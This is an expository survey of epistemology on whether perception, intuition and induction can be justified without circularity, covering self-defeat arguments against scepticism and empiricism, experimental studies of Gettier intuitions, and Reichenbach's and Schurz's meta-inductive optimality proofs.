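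Duncan Pritchard raised a more basic objection in 2005. Wright defends entitlement partly by arguing that someone who refused to take anything for granted would end in "cognitive paralysis". That is a reason to want to trust our senses, but it has no bearing on whether they are reliable. In 1993 Alston openly made a practical argument of this kind. He argued that it is reasonable to keep our established ways of forming beliefs because they would be very hard to give up and we could not defend their replacements any better. Sceptics can accept this, because they doubt that our beliefs are likely to be true, not that it is sensible to go on living as we do. Alston later dropped this defence.

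David Enoch and Joshua Schechter, who had objected to simply calling modus ponens basic, proposed a more exact account in 2008. They hold that we are rationally required to pursue some projects, such as explaining what goes on around us. A thinker is justified in relying on a basic method if she can succeed in such a project by using it and could not succeed if it failed. For example, if inferring the best explanation does not lead us to true explanations, we have no other way of finding them. A crystal ball does not qualify, because we can pursue all our required projects without one.

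Enoch and Schechter regard this as a reason for belief in the full sense, not only for action, because rationality itself requires the projects. A hiker lost in fog who finds only one path can reasonably take it, since if it does not lead down, nothing will. But its being the only path does not make it more likely to lead down. Accounts like these can show that we do nothing wrong in trusting perception and reason, and they give a principled reason not to trust the crystal ball in the same way. A rationalist can use them to defend intuition, and an empiricist to defend induction. But they include no argument that a method we cannot do without is likely to reach the truth.

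### Whether scepticism defeats itself

Even if no argument shows that our sources of belief are reliable, the sceptic's argument may fail. In *Reasoning one's Way out of Skepticism*, Susanna Rinard tries to show that it does, using only premises that many sceptics could accept.

1. The sceptic about the external world says that everything would seem the same to you if you were a brain that someone kept in a vat and fed with false experiences. Your evidence does not favour the ordinary view over this one, so you are not justified in your ordinary beliefs.
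2. Everything would also seem the same if the brain had existed for only a minute and had come with false memories. By the same reasoning, you are not justified in your beliefs about the past.
3. Some reasoning is too long to hold in mind all at once. When you reach the conclusion, you only seem to remember having worked through the earlier steps. If you are not justified in trusting your memory, you are not justified in believing the conclusion.
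4. The reasoning that led from step 1 to step 3 is itself too long to hold in mind all at once.
5. So anyone who accepts it ends up believing something while also believing that it is not rational to believe it, and this combination is irrational.

Rinard concludes that we can't rationally accept scepticism about the external world. She thinks we can't rationally suspend judgement about it either, because we would then have to suspend judgement about long chains of reasoning too, including the one that led us to suspend judgement. She also argues that rationality can't forbid every attitude towards a question, so the remaining option is to believe that scepticism is false.

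Rinard considers the objection that a being with a larger memory could hold the sceptic's whole argument in mind at once and accept it without conflict. If you know that a cleverer version of yourself would be a sceptic, the objection goes, you should be one too. She answers that we should usually believe what our cleverer selves would believe, but not when doing so would leave us with beliefs that defeat themselves. This reply is consistent, but Rinard grants that she has not found a false premise in the sceptic's argument.

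Mark Satta (2023), in *Reasoning One's Way Back into Skepticism*, points out that many sceptics set a very high standard for knowledge and deny that we meet it, but allow that we have justified beliefs. Such a sceptic can still trust her memory, and any long argument she remembers, without claiming to know that the argument is sound. Step 3 therefore does not apply to her, but it does apply to the sceptic who denies that we have any justification, whose position is more threatening.

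Mikael Janvid's *The False Hope of Self-Undermining Arguments against Skepticism* (2025) also defends that sceptic. Besides attacking one step of Rinard's reasoning, Janvid distinguishes rationality from justification. Rinard's conclusion is about which combinations of attitudes are rational, whereas the sceptic was asking whether anything supports our beliefs. Janvid also objects that the threat remains until someone shows what is wrong with the sceptic's arguments. And if those arguments do undermine themselves, Janvid thinks this can be used to support a Pyrrhonian scepticism. Sextus would have agreed, since he expected his arguments to eliminate themselves along with everything else they removed. Rinard anticipates this response, replying that people who suspend judgement about everything can no longer say why they should resist believing that they have hands. That is a problem for someone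 who thinks she ought to resist, but Sextus followed appearances without claiming to have a reason.

A sceptic who wants to assert something might borrow the idea of trust without evidence. *Meta-Philosophical Skepticism, Self-Defeat and Pragmatic Justification* (Liu 2025) defends philosophers who think experts disagree so widely that we should suspend judgement about all philosophical claims. Their principle that such disagreement requires suspending judgement is itself a disputed philosophical claim, so they seem to have to give it up. Liu answers that they may still have practical reasons to use it, even if the disagreement defeats their evidence for it. Anyone who defends perception by its usefulness can hardly object to this kind of reason. But the practical reasons for trusting perception seem stronger, because we could not get through a day without it, while most people manage well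 without the sceptic's principle.

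## Whether empiricism defeats itself, and whether rationalism does better

Rinard argued that nobody can rationally accept scepticism, because the sceptic's reasoning counts against itself. Rationalists have made a similar charge against empiricists. George Bealer made it most fully in *The Incoherence of Empiricism* (1992), his half of a symposium with P. F. Strawson. His target is the radical empiricism of Quine's followers, which he reduces to three principles:

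- (i) A person's evidence consists of her experiences and observations.
- (ii) The only theory she is justified in accepting, as a whole or in part, is the simplest comprehensive one that accounts for most or all of her evidence.
- (iii) The natural sciences, with the logic and mathematics they need, make up that theory.

Bealer uses "evidence" to mean whatever counts in favour of a belief unless something outweighs it. He finds (ii) and (iii) plausible but objects to (i) because it leaves out intuition.

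Philosophers treat intuitions as evidence. Many defined knowledge as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In Bealer's version, a driver passes field after field of what look like sheep and believes that there is a sheep in the field beside him. The animals he can see are poodles, but one real sheep happens to be hidden among them. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, yet it seems clear that he does not know there is a sheep there. Philosophers gave up the definition largely because of their intuitions about such cases.

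For Bealer, an intuition is a seeming, not a belief or a hunch. It still seems to him that every property determines a set, although Russell's paradox has convinced him that this is false. The content of an a priori intuition must also seem necessary. It seems obvious that a house will fall if undermined, but we can conceive of its staying up, so he calls this a physical intuition, not an a priori one.

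### The dilemma about starting points

To apply (i) and (ii), empiricists must first decide what counts as an observation, a theory, an explanation or a simple theory. Bealer argues that doing so causes problems for them.

1. Empiricists settle these starting points by intuition. For example, they find it obvious that seeing is observation and that remembering is not.
2. Their intuitions about starting points are either reliable or unreliable.
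3. If they are unreliable, the errors spread to the whole theory built on them, and the theory is unreliable too.
4. If they are reliable, then whatever makes them so should also make our intuitions about evidence reliable. We have many intuitions that intuitions are evidence. So intuitions are evidence, and (i) is false.
5. Either way, we are not justified in accepting the theory that empiricists tell us to accept.

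Empiricists cannot count on correcting bad starting points later, because a person who is wrong about what counts as an observation or an explanation has nothing sound left to make the correction with. Bealer grants that people often correct errors when some of their other judgements are sound. Someone with astigmatism, for example, can discover that she misjudges shapes, because her touch and her judgements of colour are still reliable.

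Step 4 is weaker. In *Intuition, Thought Experiments, and the A Priori* (2012), Albert Casullo points out that many empiricists do not have the intuition Bealer relies on, since intuition strikes them as mysterious. A person can also be good at telling observations from memories but not at judging what is evidence for what. He also doubts that intuitions about starting points are a priori. Bealer sorts intuitions by how they feel, and the feeling that something must be so does not show whether past experience produced it.

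The American philosopher Hilary Kornblith thinks that our intuitions come from experience. He compares the philosopher's examples to obvious samples of a natural kind, which we recognise at once because of background knowledge we cannot detect by introspection. Casullo replies that Kornblith has not shown this, and that only psychologists could settle it. So an empiricist can use her intuitions without contradicting herself if they come from experience, but so far she has only assumed that they do.

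### Visualism and the political authority

Bealer next challenges empiricists to justify leaving out a source of evidence that everyone uses. He compares them with "visualists", who accept only visual experience as evidence. Visualism is plainly arbitrary, and he asks what makes empiricism different.

The empiricist could answer that her theory counts as justified by its own standard and visualism does not. Bealer replies that the visualist might be able to say the same, because theories that count as justified by their own standards are easy to construct "with the use of logicians' tricks". His simplest example is a theory called Jack, which consists of the claim that Jack is the only theory anyone is justified in accepting. Jack fully meets its own standard, but this gives nobody a reason to believe it.

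Bealer argues that the empiricist must therefore start from our ordinary ways of justifying beliefs, which include ways of criticising a source of evidence, and show that intuition fails by those standards. The ordinary tests are whether a source is consistent, whether other people corroborate it, and whether other sources confirm it. Reading tea leaves fails all three. Bealer thinks that intuitions about particular cases pass, because each person's intuitions mostly agree with one another, other people share them, and experience seldom contradicts them. When two intuitions seem to conflict, we can usually resolve the conflict by drawing a distinction. For instance, there seem to be fewer odd numbers than whole numbers, but also just as many, since we can pair them off one to one. Both intuitions are right, in different senses of "fewer".

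We can also test a source of evidence by building the best theory from all the other sources and checking whether that theory implies that the source is reliable. Suppose people treat the pronouncements of a political authority as evidence, and he avoids saying anything that anyone could check. We should reject his pronouncements if our other evidence gives no reason to think him reliable. But we should not reject touch just because a theory built on sight alone does not support the reliability of touch. Bealer explains the difference by saying that touch is intuitively as basic as sight, while the authority is intuitively less basic than the senses. He says intuition also seems as basic as experience, so empiricists are not entitled to use this test against intuition.

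In this argument, intuition decides which sources can be used to judge intuition. Casullo shows that if the authority's followers have the intuition that his word is as basic as sight, then by Bealer's rule they may not use the senses to test him, and his word remains evidence for them. This is the same stalemate that Bealer found in the empiricist's attempt to approve of her own theory. The argument does show that empiricists need to explain why they leave intuition out. But it doesn't show that they can't, because the lack of any known way for intuition to reach its objects would be a relevant difference from touch.

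### A science with no use for "justified"

The third argument applies Quine's principles to themselves, as critics had done with the verification principle.

1. Suppose (i), (ii) and (iii) are true. Then a claim is justified only if it belongs to the simplest formulation of the natural sciences.
2. That formulation does not contain the words "justified", "evidence" or "simplest explanation", because scientists do not need them to explain what we observe.
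3. Nor does it contain the means to define them. Quine's followers hold that science can do without definitions and synonyms, and that we are therefore not justified in making claims about them.
4. So (i), (ii) and (iii), which use these words, do not belong to it.
5. So (i), (ii) and (iii) are unjustified by their own standard.

Bealer thinks the best reply is to find a scientific stand-in for each word. Let J be some complicated description of people's brains and behaviour that is meant to replace "justified". Science might then include a principle like (ii) with J in place of "justified". But an empiricist needs a reason to think that J has anything to do with justification. Defining "justified" as J would connect them, but Quine's science cannot include such a definition. Without it, J is one of infinitely many descriptions that logicians could devise to get the three principles approved.

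This is a strong argument against anyone who accepts both (iii) and Quine's austere view of what science contains. Casullo observes that most empiricists today reject that view. They think that scientists should decide whether to use concepts of meaning, and linguists and psychologists do use them. Such an empiricist can say that "justified" belongs to the psychology of inquiry, much as "healthy" belongs to medicine, and that experience supports her theory of it. Her position may still be false, but Bealer's argument does not show that it is self-defeating. The argument also does not apply to moderate empiricists, who accept a priori justification for analytic truths.

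Bealer proposes "moderate rationalism", which replaces (i) with the principle that a person's evidence consists of her experiences and her intuitions. The simplest theory that explains both will include philosophy as well as science, and he expects philosophy to include this principle. So moderate rationalism would count as justified by its own standard. This adds little support, because Bealer finds it easy to construct theories that meet their own standards. It matters more that moderate rationalism does not defeat itself, but neither does the looser kind of empiricism. Whether moderate rationalism meets its own standard also depends on whether people's intuitions in fact favour counting intuitions as evidence.

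### BonJour's argument from inference

BonJour's main argument in *In Defense of Pure Reason* concerns what empiricists would have to give up, not whether they contradict themselves. The version that The Information Philosopher quotes from his profile goes roughly as follows.

1. Experience directly gives us reasons for some beliefs, such as that this loaf is nourishing me now.
2. We also have good reasons for beliefs about the past, the future, unobserved things and laws of nature.
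3. We have a good reason for one of these further beliefs only if we have a good reason to accept a conditional statement, that if the observations are so, the further belief is true.
4. The conditional is not itself something we directly experience, so our reason for it must be a priori.
5. So either we have a priori reasons, or the beliefs in step 2 are unjustified.

BonJour thinks that giving up those beliefs would be "intellectual suicide" (quoted in Mosser 1999, *BonJour, Kant, and the A Priori*). He adds that any good argument against a priori justification must itself rely on a priori justification.

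BonJour does not offer this as a proof of rationalism. In a passage quoted in *The Rationalist's Dilemma* (Morlock 2006), he concedes that any general a priori argument for rationalism would beg the question. He thinks an empirical argument would also be circular, since it would need a priori principles of inference. So his case depends on examples such as the red and green surface, and on the failure of rival accounts. Morlock points out that even if the argument works, it shows only that some beliefs have a priori justification, not that rational insight provides it. To show that rational insight provides it, BonJour also has to refute the moderate empiricist. Hume helps him here, because the conditional about bread is not true by meaning.

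Step 3 is open to the Tortoise's objection. If I need a reason to accept "if the observations are so, the next loaf will nourish" before I may infer anything, I seem to need a further reason to accept the inference from that conditional, and so on. Boghossian raised this difficulty against BonJour in 2001. BonJour can reply that an insight is not an extra premise but the act of seeing that the conclusion follows. An empiricist may then ask why she cannot also infer from past loaves to the next one without an extra premise. If she says that this habit of inference is reliable, BonJour will answer that its reliability gives her no reason to believe anything unless she has evidence of it. Whether his argument succeeds therefore depends largely on whether a justified person needs a reason of her own, which reliabilists deny.

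BonJour also has to produce the a priori reason. He argues that when the proportion of cases that turn out one way stays steady over many varied observations, it is highly likely, a priori, that something other than chance explains this, and that the most likely explanation is a real regularity in nature. If each loaf had an even chance of nourishing, twenty nourishing loaves in a row would be about a one in a million coincidence.

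This argument is a priori and its conclusion is only probable, a combination Hume did not consider. It makes chance a very implausible explanation. But a regularity that holds only until the end of the year explains equally well how bread has behaved so far. BonJour thinks that a real regularity involves a tendency of things to keep behaving as they do, not just a past pattern. Even so, we need a reason to think that lasting tendencies are more probable than temporary ones. If we simply see that they are, the defence of induction rests on an insight that Hume would say he lacks.

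### Does rationalism escape the same objections?

Casullo argues that every objection BonJour raises against empiricism applies equally to rationalism. He argues this about generality, reasons for trusting a method, and revision, but not equally well in each case.

According to the objection from generality, experience cannot directly justify principles of inference, because it shows us only particular things, the principles are general, and no state of mind can directly justify a belief that goes beyond the state's content. Casullo asks whether rational insight does any better. BonJour says that in thought we grasp the properties themselves, such as redness and greenness, and see that they exclude each other. To explain this without comparing it to perception, he suggests that a thought about triangles has a complex property of which triangularity is a component, though the thought itself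 is not triangular. Casullo replies that this explains at most how a thought can be about triangular things. BonJour has not explained why a thought about particular things could justify a general belief if an experience of them could not.

This is a fair criticism of BonJour's theory of thought, but rationalists do not need that theory to answer the objection. On Bealer's account, when I consider the colours, it seems to me that nothing can be red and green all over. The content of this intuition is already general, so a belief with the same content does not go beyond it. Seeing a surface never has general content. This gives rationalism a limited advantage, because a general intuition can still be false. It can seem to a gambler, for example, that a run of red always makes black due.

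Casullo's reply about reasons for trusting a method is stronger. BonJour asks a coherentist of Quine's kind why a simpler or more conservative system of beliefs would be more likely to be true. Casullo asks in turn why a belief based on apparent insight would be likely to be true. An a priori answer would rely on insight, and BonJour says that an empirical answer would make the justification no longer a priori. BonJour rejects the question, saying that anyone who asks for a further reason shows "a refusal to take rational insight seriously as a basis for justification". But the coherentist can reject BonJour's question in the same way, by saying that coherence is a good reason in itself.

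BonJour argues that insight differs from coherence because coherence depends on principles such as non-contradiction, which need justification from elsewhere, while insight depends on nothing further. Casullo answers that this assumes what the coherentist denies. Insight does differ from coherence in seeming to show a thinker why a claim must be true, but a mistaken insight seems to do so too. So Casullo's second parity claim seems right, and BonJour should not ask others the question if he may refuse it himself.

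Neither side does better on revision either. Casullo's example of the rationalist with conflicting insights answers BonJour's charge that Quine's followers could always revise their standards. In practice, both sides keep what they find best supported, and neither can justify doing so without using the judgements in question.

### Why should intuitions be reliable?

Even if both sides may refuse to defend their basic method, they are on equal terms only if each can explain equally well how its method could work. Empiricists can explain a good deal about perception. For example, light bounces off a tomato, enters the eye and causes an accurate belief about the tomato. This explanation is epistemically circular because it relies on perception, but scientists could have relied on perception and still failed to find such an explanation. It is less clear how a rationalist could explain our knowledge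 of numbers, or of what is possible.

Paul Benacerraf posed the problem for mathematics in 1973. On the most natural account of what makes mathematics true, mathematical statements are about abstract objects, which have no causes or effects. But knowing about a thing seems to require some causal connection with it, so if that account is right, it is hard to see how anyone could know mathematics. Many philosophers have since rejected the causal requirement, and in 1989 Hartry Field restated the problem without it.

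1. Mathematicians' beliefs are nearly all true, if there are mathematical objects as most people suppose.
2. Such a striking match between beliefs and facts calls for an explanation.
3. If the facts have no influence on the believers, nor the believers on the facts, and nothing influences both, it seems impossible in principle to explain the match.
4. If we think it impossible in principle to explain our reliability about some subject, we should doubt our beliefs about it.

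Field gives the example of someone who claims that a man's beliefs about daily events in a remote village in Nepal are nearly all correct, though the man has no connection with the village. We would not believe the claim.

Field can ask why our beliefs about numbers are true, since we could have had different ones. A rationalist may reply that two and three had to make five, so nothing needs explaining, but that does not explain why we believe they make five.

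Bealer answers without mentioning causes. In a note to his 1992 paper, he says that nobody could have a concept without largely reliable intuitions about how it applies. Someone who regularly called 4 and 6 prime and denied that 5 was would not have the concept of a prime number. He developed the idea in a later essay, which Harvard's *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)* (2007) outlines for students. In that essay, a source of evidence is basic only if it has the right kind of reliable tie to the truth, and intuition has that tie because of what it takes to have a concept.

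The idea that understanding a concept brings knowledge of how it applies explains well why our judgements about "prime" or "bachelor" are mostly right. It explains less well how we could be right about the world. The mathematicians who thought that every property determines a set understood the words they used, but the principle was false. A moderate empiricist can accept the idea, because it is close to her own account of analytic truth. A rationalist also needs intuition to be reliable about truths that go beyond our concepts.

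BonJour answers that redness itself is somehow part of a thought about red, so the thinker does not need to reach outside the thought to grasp it. Boghossian complained that nobody has explained how an act of insight could reveal which properties exclude each other. BonJour replied that nobody has explained consciousness either, and we don't therefore deny that we are conscious. Morlock finds the comparison persuasive but thinks it undermines the rationalist's claim that philosophy is independent of science, since we presumably look partly to science for an account of consciousness. Other rationalists also think rational intuitions need explaining. *In Defense of Intuitions: A New Rationalist Manifesto*, by Chapman, Ellis and colleagues, treats this as a core problem.

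### Evolution and the circle

Natural selection might explain why we reason reliably about numbers even if our minds have no contact with them. Someone who sees two wolves enter a cave and one leave is safer concluding that one is still inside. People who reasoned badly left fewer descendants, so those alive now reason fairly well. In *Global Evolutionary Arguments*, Machuca compares two general arguments. Both start from the premises that evolution shaped how we form beliefs and selects only for survival and reproduction. If true beliefs help survival more than false ones, we may conclude that we are justified in thinking our faculties reliable, but if false beliefs can help just as much, we seem to have no such justification.

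The favourable argument is epistemically circular, since we use the faculties in question both to learn about evolution and to draw the conclusion. The unfavourable one undermines itself because it relies on the same faculties. Alvin Plantinga, who argues that people who believe in evolution without God cannot trust their own minds, describes the resulting loop. If I doubt my faculties, I should also doubt the argument that made me doubt them. I then lose my reason for doubt and trust my faculties again, which gives me reason to accept the argument again. Machuca suggests that the two arguments may be equally bad, so that we should suspend judgement about whether our faculties are reliable.

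Perhaps they are not equal. Field asked for an explanation, and an explanation may use what we already believe, as an eye doctor uses her own eyes to study vision. A person who has no prior reason to doubt her reasoning can learn from biology why it is reliable about things like wolves. But Plantinga remarks that even if evolution favoured reliable perception and memory, this reliability would not extend to abstract beliefs that make no difference to survival. Being right about infinite sets, for example, did not help our ancestors escape predators. The explanation also uses logic, so it cannot show a person who doubts logic that logic is sound.

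### Huemer's principle

The philosopher Michael Huemer denies that we need an explanation of this kind before we can trust how things seem. His principle of phenomenal conservatism, introduced in *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception* (2001), is that if something seems true to a person, she thereby has some justification for believing it, as long as she has no reason to doubt it. The principle applies equally to perception and intuition, so an empiricist who accepts it for perception needs a reason to reject it for intuition.

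Huemer argues that it is self-defeating to reject his principle that seemings by themselves give some justification for belief. We base nearly all our beliefs on how things seem to us, and a belief is unjustified if its basis does not justify it. So if seemings justified nothing, the belief that they justify nothing would be unjustified. This argument works against the claim that seemings never justify beliefs, but a reliabilist rejects Huemer's principle without defeating herself. She holds that seemings justify beliefs when they come from a reliable process, and she thinks the seemings behind her own theory do.

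The principle may also be too permissive. Peter Markie imagines an expert prospector and a novice looking at the same nugget. It seems to the expert to be gold because he has learned what gold looks like, and to the novice because he badly wants it to be. By Huemer's principle, both have some justification. Huemer can say that the novice is reasonable as long as he doesn't know that his wish is making the nugget seem to be gold. That fits the view that justification depends on how things seem to the believer. But then a seeming that has nothing to do with the truth can justify a belief, which is the possibility that worried Field about mathematics.

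Huemer can reply to Field that lacking an explanation is not yet a reason for doubt, since people trusted their eyes for millennia before anyone understood vision. But Field argues that an explanation looks impossible in principle. Huemer's reply therefore works better for logic and simple arithmetic, where evolution offers a partial explanation, than for metaphysics.

### Testing intuition by experience

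Casullo thinks rationalists should stop looking for a priori arguments against empiricists and instead collect empirical evidence for intuition. He notes that rationalists have been slow to use the advantage of recognising two sources of justification, intuition and experience. They can use experience, which their opponents already trust, to check intuition, whereas an empiricist who recognises only experience can't support it without circularity.

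BonJour objected that empirical support for the reliability of intuition would make the justification intuition provides empirical. Casullo answers that a child who sees that 7 + 5 must equal 12 needs no evidence that intuition is reliable, but a philosopher who claims that such insights justify beliefs does. BonJour also objected that any inference from the evidence must rest on a priori principles. Casullo replies that empiricists already accept ordinary inductive reasoning, and so should accept its result.

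The project would first require rationalists to agree on what an intuition is. Casullo collects five of their descriptions, which range from insight into the nature of properties to an inclination to believe something because one understands it. Timothy Williamson doubts that there is any special state, since he finds in himself only the inclination to believe. Rationalists would then have to list every kind of belief they think intuition justifies, including the discredited ones, and find out whether it does better on some subjects than on others. Psychologists would have to discover which processes produce intuitions and whether these depend on past experience.

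The best-known experiments bear on a narrower matter, Bealer's claim that other people share our intuitions. In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001), Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave short stories to students at Rutgers University. In one, Bob believes that Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. He doesn't know that the Buick was stolen and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students said whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

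| Students | Number | "Only believes" |
|---|---|---|
| Western background | 66 | 74% |
| East Asian background | 23 | 43% |
| Indian subcontinent background | 23 | 39% |

This result has not held up. Two of the groups were very small, and in 2015 Hamid Seyedsayamdost and, separately, Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan published studies that repeated the experiment and found no significant difference. If it had held up, it would have been awkward for philosophers who assumed that everyone shared their reaction to Gettier's cases.

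In *Gettier Across Cultures* (2017), Edouard Machery, Stich and colleagues tested people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States in their own languages. In one story, a man called Paul telephones a hospital and hears that it has admitted a woman with his wife's name. She is a different woman, but his wife is in another hospital, so he is right that his wife is in hospital. The study found that people in all four countries did not count some justified true beliefs as knowledge. A second study the same year, *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, covered 24 sites and 17 languages and again found this intuition widespread, though its strength varied.

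Other work concerns how far to trust experiments like these. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (2021), Florian Cova and colleagues had 20 teams repeat 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015, and about 70% of the results held up. Findings about differences between groups of people held up less often than findings about how people respond to different stories. Joshua Knobe concluded in 2019 that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across groups. In 2022, Stich and Machery called this picture badly misleading and cited many studies that report differences. Their dispute with Knobe covers more than Gettier's cases, on which the evidence for broad agreement is now fairly good.

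Broad agreement gives Bealer some of the corroboration he claimed, but it does not show where the intuition comes from. Machery and colleagues suggest that people everywhere may share an inborn set of ideas about knowledge. If so, the intuition could be widespread whether or not it is reasonable, like an inborn fear of snakes. Kornblith would say that people agree because they have had similar experience of others who know things and others who get lucky. Bealer could add that the experimenters recorded answers but did not ask whether the answers struck people as necessary. That is a good reason not to treat disagreement in such studies as refuting his view, but it also means that agreement in them does not give him much support.

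The test may also be impossible to fail. Ernest Sosa replied to the 2001 study that people who answer differently may mean different things by "know", in which case they do not disagree. Bealer mentions the related idea that if we interpret other people charitably, we will inevitably find that their intuitions largely agree with ours. But if researchers explain away every disagreement as a difference of meaning, agreement is no more evidence for intuition than Roxanne's ten readings were for her gauge. The intuitions would then show how each of us uses a word, as a moderate empiricist would expect.

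In some subjects, experience does provide a test that our intuitions could fail. Counting objects confirms our intuitions about small sums, but intuitions about probability often turn out to be wrong. In the Monty Hall problem, a player picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers a switch. Switching seems to most people to make no difference, yet anyone who plays the game a few hundred times will find that it wins about two times in three. Bealer might call the mistake a hasty judgement instead of an intuition, but he would need a way to tell the two apart before seeing the result.

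Such checks can test only part of what rationalists claim. Finding a surface that was red and green all over would have shown that the intuition about colours was wrong, but nobody has found one. This supports the belief that no such surfaces exist, but it does not show that none could exist, which is the part rationalists say we need reason to know.

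## From proving a method reliable to proving it optimal

Descartes, Black and Alston each tried to show that a method is reliable, and each had to rely on that method to do it. Some philosophers have since tried to prove something weaker, that a method is optimal, meaning that no other available method does better. An optimal method can still fail if the others fail too. Hume's argument does not rule out such a proof, because the proof makes no claim about how the future will go.

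### Reichenbach's argument

Hans Reichenbach made the best-known early attempt in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He accepted that nobody can show that induction will succeed. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, quotes Reichenbach's comparison with a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that "if there is any remedy, it is an operation", which gives the patient a good reason to have it.

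Reichenbach defended the rule that we should expect the proportion observed so far to hold in the long run. If 90 of the last 100 days were dry, we should expect 90% of days to be dry. He considered two possibilities. Either the proportion of dry days eventually settles at a fixed value, in which case nature is uniform in this respect, or it never settles. Bakshi (2025) sets out the argument as a table in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*.

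| | Nature is uniform | Nature is not uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Succeeds | Fails |
| Any other method | Succeeds or fails | Fails |

If the proportion settles, the rule by definition eventually gives the right value. If it never settles, there is no value for any method to find. Either way, people lose nothing by using induction.

The mistake is in the bottom right-hand cell. Suppose one dry day is followed by two wet ones, then four dry, eight wet, and so on. The proportion of dry days swings between about one third and two thirds forever, but anyone who spots the pattern can forecast every day correctly. An oracle who foresaw the weather could succeed even if there were no pattern.

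Another problem is that many other rules would also succeed in a uniform world. Someone could forecast no dry days until she had a million observations, then follow Reichenbach's rule, and she would still eventually find the right value. Sterkenburg points out in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that if long-run success were enough to justify a forecast, any forecast for tomorrow would be justified.

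Reichenbach replied that if the oracle kept being right, we could infer by induction that she would go on being right, and follow her. But he did not show that one rule could both forecast the weather and judge the forecasters. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam later proved that no rule of the ordinary kind is optimal. For any such rule, we can imagine weather that is always the opposite of what the rule forecasts. Another rule that reverses those forecasts would then always be right.

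### Schurz's prediction game

Since 2008 the philosopher Gerhard Schurz has developed Reichenbach's reply into a proof, using results from machine learning. He applies induction to methods instead of events, and calls this meta-induction. The proof concerns a game with many rounds, in each of which several methods forecast the next event with a number from 0 to 1, such as 0.9 for a 90% chance of rain. The outcome counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. A method's score for the round is 1 minus the distance between its forecast and the outcome, and its success rate is its average score so far.

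Mia, a meta-inductivist, also plays. Before she makes her own forecast, she can see the forecasts and past scores of a finite pool of other methods. The pool may include Black's rule, counter-induction and people who claim to be clairvoyant. Schurz assumes nothing about the events, which may be regular, chaotic or chosen by a demon.

Mia might copy whichever method has done best so far. This often works, but it can go very badly. Suppose she has four forecasters to choose from, and each is wrong on exactly the days when she copies them. Mia is then wrong every day, while the four are right three quarters of the time on average. Something similar happens in a stock-market bubble, when so many people follow a successful tipster into the same share that its price crashes.

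Schurz's solution is to mix the forecasts. Each method's weight is its success rate minus Mia's, or zero if the difference is negative. Suppose Mia's success rate is 0.7 and the pool contains three methods.

| Method | Success rate | Weight | Forecast for tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.1 |

Her forecast is the weighted average, (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.6) / (0.10 + 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.15 = 0.8. If no method is ahead of her, she can take the plain average of all the forecasts, as Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz suggest in *Meta-inductive Probability Aggregation and Optimal Scoring* (2018).

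Schurz (2020), in *Metainduction*, gives the resulting theorem. After *n* rounds with *m* methods,

(best success rate in the pool) − (Mia's success rate) ≤ √(*m*/*n*).

With three methods, Mia is at most 0.1 behind the best after 300 rounds, and at most 0.01 behind after 30,000. This holds whatever the events are and whatever the other methods do.

The proof uses each method's lead, which is its total score minus Mia's. If the success rates in the table are for 100 rounds, A's lead is 10, B's is 5 and C's is −20.

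1. Square every positive lead and add the squares. Here this gives 100 + 25 = 125.
2. Suppose it rains tomorrow. A scores 0.9, B scores 0.6 and Mia scores 0.8, so A's lead grows by 0.1 and B's shrinks by 0.2. Multiplying each change by the lead it changes gives 10 × 0.1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0. If it stays dry, the signs are reversed and the result is again 0. Mia's weights ensure that this sum is never positive.
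3. So the total in step 1 can grow only by the squares of the changes themselves, here 0.01 + 0.04. No lead changes by more than 1 in a round, so the total grows by at most *m* per round.
4. After *n* rounds the total is at most *m* × *n*, and so no lead is greater than √(*mn*). Dividing by *n* gives √(*m*/*n*).

Schurz now prefers weights that grow exponentially with a method's success. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz 2024) reports that these weights keep Mia's shortfall to at most 1.77 × √(ln *m*/*n*), where *m* is the number of methods and *n* the number of rounds. With a thousand methods and ten thousand rounds, this limit is less than 0.05, compared with 0.32 for the older one.

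The scoring must be convex, meaning that the penalty for a mixture of two forecasts is never greater than the average of their separate penalties. Mia must also be able to mix forecasts. If she has to say "rain" or "dry", a demon can make her wrong every day, while one of "always rain" and "always dry" will be right at least half the time. Schurz's remedy is a team of meta-inductivists who divide their forecasts. If the mixture is 0.8, eight out of ten say "rain". The team's average success then comes close to the best in the pool, and its members can share the gains. Mia could also choose at random, but the theorem would then hold only if the weather did not depend on her choices, and someone answering Hume cannot assume that.

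### From meta-induction to the next loaf

Nothing in the theorem favours ordinary induction. For that, Schurz adds a premise from experience.

1. Whatever happens, meta-induction will do about as well in the long run as the best method available to us.
2. It is reasonable to use a method of which this is true.
3. So far, inductive methods have been more successful than non-inductive ones such as clairvoyance.
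4. So meta-induction now favours induction.
5. So it is now reasonable to rely on induction, for example in expecting the next loaf to nourish us.

Step 3 appeals to a track record, as Black did, but this time the rule applied to the record has an independent defence. If Ivy and the counter-inductive Colin are both in Mia's pool, with success rates of 0.8 and 0.2, Colin soon gets no weight. He could propose a counter-inductive version of meta-induction that favours the methods with the worst records, but there is no such theorem about that version. In a world where Ivy was always right and Colin always wrong, it would follow Colin forever. So, unlike the circular defences of induction, Schurz's argument cannot also be used to defend the opposite rule.

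Sterkenburg objects that step 3 is too weak to support step 4. If induction has a weight of 0.10 and fifty rivals have 0.01 each, the rivals have 0.50 together and can outvote it. So step 4 requires induction to have been far more successful than its rivals, not just more successful. Induction probably meets this requirement where its record is good. If one method stays clearly ahead, Mia's success rate approaches that method's, and any rival with a lower rate eventually loses its weight. For share prices, where no method has a very good record, the argument gives induction little support.

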